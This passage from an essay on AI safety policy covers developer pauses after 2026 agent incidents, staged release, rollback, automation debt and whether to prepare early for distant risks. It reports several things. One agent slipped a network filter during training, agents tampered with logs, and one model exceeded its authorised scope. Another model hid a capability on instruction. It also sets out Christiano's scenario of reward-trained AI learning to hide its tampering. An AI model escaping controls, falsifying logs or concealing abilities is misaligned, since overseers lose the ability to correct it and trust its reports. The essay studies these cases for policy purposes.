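There is a reasonable argument for this exception, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the exception applies when competition is closest. If two developers with this policy are level, neither has a significant lead, so the policy requires neither to pause, even if each would prefer that both paused.

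Developers paused some work later in the year. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

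OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

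On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Only the first of these pauses at OpenAI clearly followed from a capability threshold. The Hugging Face breach and the September escape involved actions by agents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of how the model tended to behave. A policy that measures only capability could miss such behaviour, because two equally capable models may differ in how often they exceed their authority. It could also miss a capability that a model hides, as Astra was able to do when OpenAI told it to.

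The pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay to address a safety problem, but weaker evidence that threshold policies reduce harm, because the company itself decided when to stop and what was enough to restart. The September escape shows that the August measures were incomplete, but we can't tell from one incident whether they made escapes less common.

### Staged release and rollback

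A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands only if the results are good. Suppose the bank sends 5 of its 50 weekly applications to a new agent for four weeks. A mistake that affects one application in 20 has a 64 per cent chance of appearing among those 20 applications, but a mistake that affects one in 200 has a chance below 10 per cent. A supplier that handles a billion requests can learn much more from 1 per cent of them.

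A larger trial doesn't help if the harm appears slowly or if the supplier measures the wrong thing. The bank's four-week trial would end long before any of the new loans defaulted. OpenAI's small test of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 was effectively a first stage, and users liked the flattering model. Staged release is best at catching frequent failures that people can recognise quickly.

*Rollback*, a return to an earlier version, can then limit the damage. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked because the update had caused the fault and the company still had an acceptable earlier model. Restoring the bank's 2026 model would not solve the problem if the cause is that applicants in 2030 differ from those in 2026.

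Rollback is harder for agents that keep memories. Suppose a bank's agent spends a month treating one employer's monthly salaries as weekly. Restoring the earlier model would not correct the agent's notes, the summaries other agents have copied from them, or the contracts customers have signed. Richard and colleagues describe methods for tracing decisions back to the records behind them. Restoring an old snapshot of the agent's memory would also discard useful information gathered since. The longer the error lasts, the more valid work the bank has to discard or sort through by hand.

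### Keeping people able to take over

If every available version is unsafe, the bank has to return to human decisions. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, a study from Santander's AI laboratory, explain why this becomes harder over time. An organisation may automate one step after another, each of which seems safe, while its manual skills fade and more of its systems come to depend on the automated ones. They call this accumulation *automation debt*, and measure its density as

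ρ = staff minutes in automated steps / staff minutes in all steps

where the minutes are what each step takes on average. If the bank automates document checks and drafting, which account for 60 of the 100 minutes an application takes, ρ is 0.6. If it also automates the remaining 40 minutes of credit assessment, ρ is 1. The protocol gives a warning at 0.8, unless a regulator requires a person to take part in at least one step.

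That exception is doubtful, because requiring a person to review decisions does not keep the person skilled. Richard and colleagues cite research on other automated systems in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering from failures. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators pay less attention and are less prepared to intervene. An officer who approves nearly everything the agent recommends may satisfy a rule about human oversight without being able to do the agent's job.

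Suppose that the bank has 16 officers who can each assess five applications a week unaided, and that a fifth of this skilled group leaves each year without replacement:

| Years after automation | Officers who can work unaided | Weekly capacity | Enough for 50 applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80 | Yes |
| 1 | 12.8 | 64 | Yes |
| 2 | 10.2 | 51 | Barely |
| 3 | 8.2 | 41 | No |

In the first two years, the bank can turn the agent off by paying for some overtime. From the third year, turning it off also means recruiting and training officers or turning applicants away. It costs still more if other departments have built software that needs the agent's output. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how rollback can become more expensive every year although the agent has not changed.

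Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include such trends in their protocol by raising or lowering each risk score by a fixed amount per year. They assume, for example, that the loss of expert knowledge adds 0.03 a year, while the risk to an organisation's resilience falls by 0.02 because AI becomes more reliable. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the evidence that people become less prepared as automation improves. They did not measure either rate in a working bank, and the weights in their risk scores came from discussions among the laboratory's own experts.

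The bank can measure more directly how well it could manage without the agent. It could have officers decide five applications a week before seeing the agent's answer, to keep them in practice and check the agent independently. It could also turn the agent off for a week each year and count how many applications the officers complete. In the example, a rehearsal at the end of the second year would show a capacity of 51, early enough for the bank to train replacements.

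## Is it better to work on distant problems now or to wait?

The bank can pay every year to keep its loan officers in practice, even though it may never need their skill, or it can wait until the loan agent fails and risk having too few skilled officers left. Researchers and governments face the same choice about problems that may appear only with later systems, and they usually know less about those problems than the bank knows about its staff.

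### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

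*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why the knowledge comes late. A new technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only after people have built products with it and used them widely. Those steps also make the technology expensive to change. Before launch, for example, the bank could cheaply require its loan agent to record the source of every figure, but it would not yet know which details matter. Three years later it would know, but several departments might have written software that depends on the agent's existing records.

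The dilemma describes a tendency, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a true dilemma. Some systems stay easy to change, as OpenAI's quick rollback of GPT-4o suggests. The dilemma also gives no reason to prefer acting early to acting late, since each can go wrong in a different way.

### The case for waiting

In 2018, the AI researcher Jon Gauthier questioned the common assumption that safety research on current systems will help with much more advanced ones. He wrote that New York in the 1890s had more than 100,000 working horses, whose manure and carcasses threatened public health. A sensible planner would have invested in removing the waste. Then cars and electric trams replaced the horses, and cities had to deal with exhaust fumes and drunk drivers instead of manure.

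According to this argument, early work can be wasted in two ways. The problem may vanish, as the horse manure problem did, or it may survive but need a different solution. Pedestrians needed protection from runaway horses and later from cars, but nobody could have developed traffic lights and airbags by studying horses. Gauthier thought most of the basic assumptions of machine learning would be obsolete within decades, including the separation of training from use and the idea that a system optimises a defined objective. If later systems don't learn from rewards, research on how to specify rewards may be useless for them.

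Gauthier supported doing some work now, but only in proportion to researchers' confidence that current methods of building AI will last. He also wanted them to look for questions that would still matter if those methods changed. But if such a change is likely, it makes sense to save some of the money until people can study the later systems directly.

Another argument for waiting is that the distant future is hard to predict. In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman pointed out that sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead but lose their advantage at longer range, because the weather becomes unpredictable. Suppose that a forecast's error starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 32 units. The forecast lasts five years. Starting with a tenth of the error extends it by only 3.3 years, and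 another tenfold reduction adds only 3.3 more.

Barak and Edelman argued that an AI with long-term goals would have little advantage over people assisted by AI with short-term goals, because extra intelligence helps less and less with long-range strategy. The same limit should apply to people's plans for AI, so a detailed plan for the systems of 2040 may be no better than a rough one. Vanessa Kosoy replied that some quantities are more predictable over long periods than the weather is. Economic growth and technical progress have followed long trends, so a planner can sometimes know the general direction of change without knowing the details.

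Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also doubt that anyone should prepare for one predicted future. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to notice problems and respond.

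Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm whatever its source. It includes early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. They call these "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops. By contrast, limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain an uncontrollable AI, but it would make matters worse if the main danger is people using AI to gain power over others.

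Building resilience costs money now, so it counts as waiting only in that it postpones choosing which problem to solve. Some resilience measures could also be regretted later. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing models openly so that defenders can use them, but accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### Why waiting may not work

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to start early. He thought people might build human-level AI without any qualitatively new ideas about intelligence, probably using reinforcement learning. In that case, the advanced system would have the same faults as current methods, and researchers could begin studying them at once. Gauthier was responding to this view, among others.

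Christiano also replied to Barak and Edelman. His reply matters here because it casts doubt on the idea that people can wait for failures and then fix them. It runs as follows:

1. A company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for good results, such as few complaints from users.
2. This rewards good code, but also code that hides trouble by altering logs or faking users' reports.
3. Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI to stop.
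4. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that take longer to discover.

If the second outcome is common, each round of repairs removes only the failures that people can see. An AI trained on short-term tasks could then acquire long-term goals that nobody intended. Steinhardt argued for early research in 2015 partly because he feared that AI would improve too fast for trial and error, but in Christiano's account trial and error makes the problem worse.

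Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40 per cent if developers kept using roughly the same techniques, and called the figure a wild guess. One objection in the discussion that followed was that businesses would have to ignore the danger for this to happen. An AI that conceals its mistakes harms the company using it, as a dishonest employee would, so the company has a motive to find the cause. Others compared the problem to climate change, where most of the harm falls on people other than the polluters. The disagreement is largely about who would be harmed by the failures, which probably differs between a faulty loan agent and a model that attacks other companies.

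The Hugging Face incident, which included attempts to tamper with logs, supports the first half of Christiano's account. There is no comparable evidence that training against such behaviour teaches agents to hide it for longer.

Victoria Krakovna, another safety researcher, argued in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) that the choice between present and distant problems was mostly a false one, because the two kinds of work hardly competed for money or people. In her view, donors who worried about advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for work on bias or privacy, and the two subjects attracted different researchers. She added that some research serves both purposes, such as work on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail).

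The point about money describes a field that was very small in 2018, and it may no longer hold. It also applied to the field as a whole, whereas a bank with one testing budget still has to divide that budget between current and distant problems. The point about research that serves both purposes is more likely to last, because such research can prove worthwhile before anyone knows whether the distant problem is real.

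### What preparing and waiting cost

A small example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a problem will arise with probability 0.3 and do harm worth 100. Preparing now costs 10. There is a probability q that the work will still apply when the problem arises, in which case it prevents all the harm.

Doing nothing costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Preparing costs

10 + 0.3 × (1 − q) × 100 = 40 − 30q

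so it beats doing nothing when q is more than one third.

Waiting differs from doing nothing if a warning arrives in time. If a warning is certain to come early enough for a full repair, which also costs 10, waiting costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. That is less than preparing, which costs at least 10 even if the work is sure to apply. If no warning will come in time, waiting costs 30.

Most real cases lie between these two. Let w be the probability that the warning comes early enough. Waiting then costs 30 − 27w. People who prepare can still make the later repair if their early work turns out not to apply, so preparing costs 10 + (1 − q)(30 − 27w), and it is cheaper than waiting when

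q > 10 / (30 − 27w)

| Chance that a warning comes in time (w) | Average cost of waiting | Preparing is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 23.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 9.75 | Never |
| 1 | 3 | Never |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger and the cost but disagree about what to do. Someone who expects little warning and thinks early work will probably apply should prepare. Someone who shares Gauthier's doubts about whether early work will apply (q), or who is confident that there will be warning (w), should wait.

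Krakovna's argument lowers the net cost of the work by counting its present benefit. If that benefit is 4, the net cost is 6, and with no warning the work beats waiting when q is above 0.2 instead of 0.33. If the benefit is 10 or more, the work is worth doing even if the distant problem never arises, as is true of a "no regret" policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for large AI risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can work from an exact model of the game, but nobody has either for an AI catastrophe. Published estimates of the risk can differ by orders of magnitude. The result in the example is sensitive to the probability of 0.3. With no warning and a probability of 0.03, the expected loss from doing nothing is 3 and preparing is never worthwhile. At 0.9, preparing is worthwhile whenever q is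 above one ninth.

The calculation therefore can't settle the argument about catastrophic AI, but it can show which facts would change someone's mind. These are the probability of harm, how far in advance a warning arrives, how long the repair takes, and how often early work carries over to later systems.

### Does early work carry over?

The arguments of Gauthier and Krakovna date from 2018 and the exchange with Barak and Edelman from 2022, so later events provide a partial test. Gauthier listed reinforcement learning and gradient-based training, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, among the assumptions that might not last, but both remain central to the language models of 2026. Training and use have become less separate, because agents now keep memories that alter their behaviour. Christiano's view that familiar methods might achieve a great deal has held up well so far,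 although Gauthier was considering changes over decades and only eight years have passed.

Descriptions of problems seem to have lasted better than solutions. The reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 is recognisable in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Krakovna's two examples also remain relevant. Developers now test language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are closely related to adversarial examples, and researchers still recommend interpretability as a check on deceptive models.

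By contrast, monitoring a model's written reasoning became less useful with GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra is still a language model that learns by familiar methods. A safeguard may depend on one feature of a design, so it can stop working without a change as large as the switch from horses to cars.

These few cases are suggestive, but nobody has counted how much of the safety research of 2018 is still useful, so any value for q is a guess. A higher guess is reasonable for work that identifies a problem or builds a way to measure it than for a safeguard designed around one type of model.

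### How much warning is there?

Methods like that of Snell and colleagues might give a developer about 5 to 12 months' notice of an ability, but only if someone has already named it. Faster progress would also shorten the notice. If a warning sign appeared two doublings of METR's task time horizon before the harm, it would come nearly 14 months ahead at the older doubling time of 207 days, but less than six months ahead at 89 days.

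People disagree about whether progress will speed up further. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research and that returns to such research are diminishing. But METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. That estimate is hard to check because it relies on the company's own measure of capability and on unpublished data.

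The slow spread of AI gives more warning of its effects on jobs than of its misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience and still expect AI to affect jobs slowly, but they stress that attackers can use a technology to do harm before organisations adopt it. They also estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access to the best would delay misuse only by months.

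*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, adds that gradual early effects do not mean that later ones will be gradual too. But it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because it is important to keep strengthening defences if attackers are gaining new abilities.

For a warning to help, people also have to act on it. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) criticises OpenAI for failing to act on signs of trouble it had spotted months before the Hugging Face breach. That warning may have come in time, but it had the same result as no warning. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September 2026, the participants consider why the breach itself changed public opinion when years of argument about human extinction had not. If people respond mainly to visible failures, waiting is tolerable only for problems whose first failure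 is small rather than disastrous.

### How long do repairs take?

Repairs take anywhere from days to years, depending on who has to make them. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days, and its pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted weeks. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Even a short repair can be hard to finish when competitors keep working. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI ended its pause and released Astra although the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez argues that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. A company may therefore be willing to spend less time on a repair than the problem needs.

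Governments might have the authority to impose a longer delay, but few have worked out how. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI development eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody designs a better one beforehand. This supports starting the design work early, even if nobody uses it for years, because there may not be enough time to do it during a crisis.

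### Preparing to respond faster

People can try to get earlier warnings and make faster repairs instead of solving a particular problem early. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue for this approach in *Radical Optionality* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026). They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include reporting requirements for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and government capacity to test new models.

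Suppose the chance of a timely warning in the earlier example is 0.25, so waiting costs 23.25. If spending 2 on inspectors and reporting systems raises that chance to 0.75, the total cost falls to 2 + 9.75 = 11.75. Preparing a specific solution that has a 0.5 chance of applying would cost about 21.6. The inspectors and reporting systems would be better than waiting at any price below 13.5, and the inspectors could also respond to problems that nobody has predicted.

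The figure of 0.75 is invented, and the benefit of such capacity is hard to measure before a government needs it. Winter and Bullock assume that it takes a long time to build, which seems likely given the European experience. They also assume that their measures would burden companies very little, but they don't demonstrate this. Finally, they argue that if AI may soon transform society, almost anything that improves the outcome is worth doing. That reasoning would justify nearly every proposal, so it doesn't help a government with a limited budget choose between them.

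Narayanan and Kapoor list many of the same measures, although they expect a much slower transformation. When people with such different forecasts agree on measures, that is a good reason to start with them, but the agreement has not led governments to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame it partly on the number of agencies and lawmakers who would have to cooperate. A single order restricting AI companies is easier to issue, so if a government neglects resilience now, restrictions may be the only measure it can take quickly when a warning comes.
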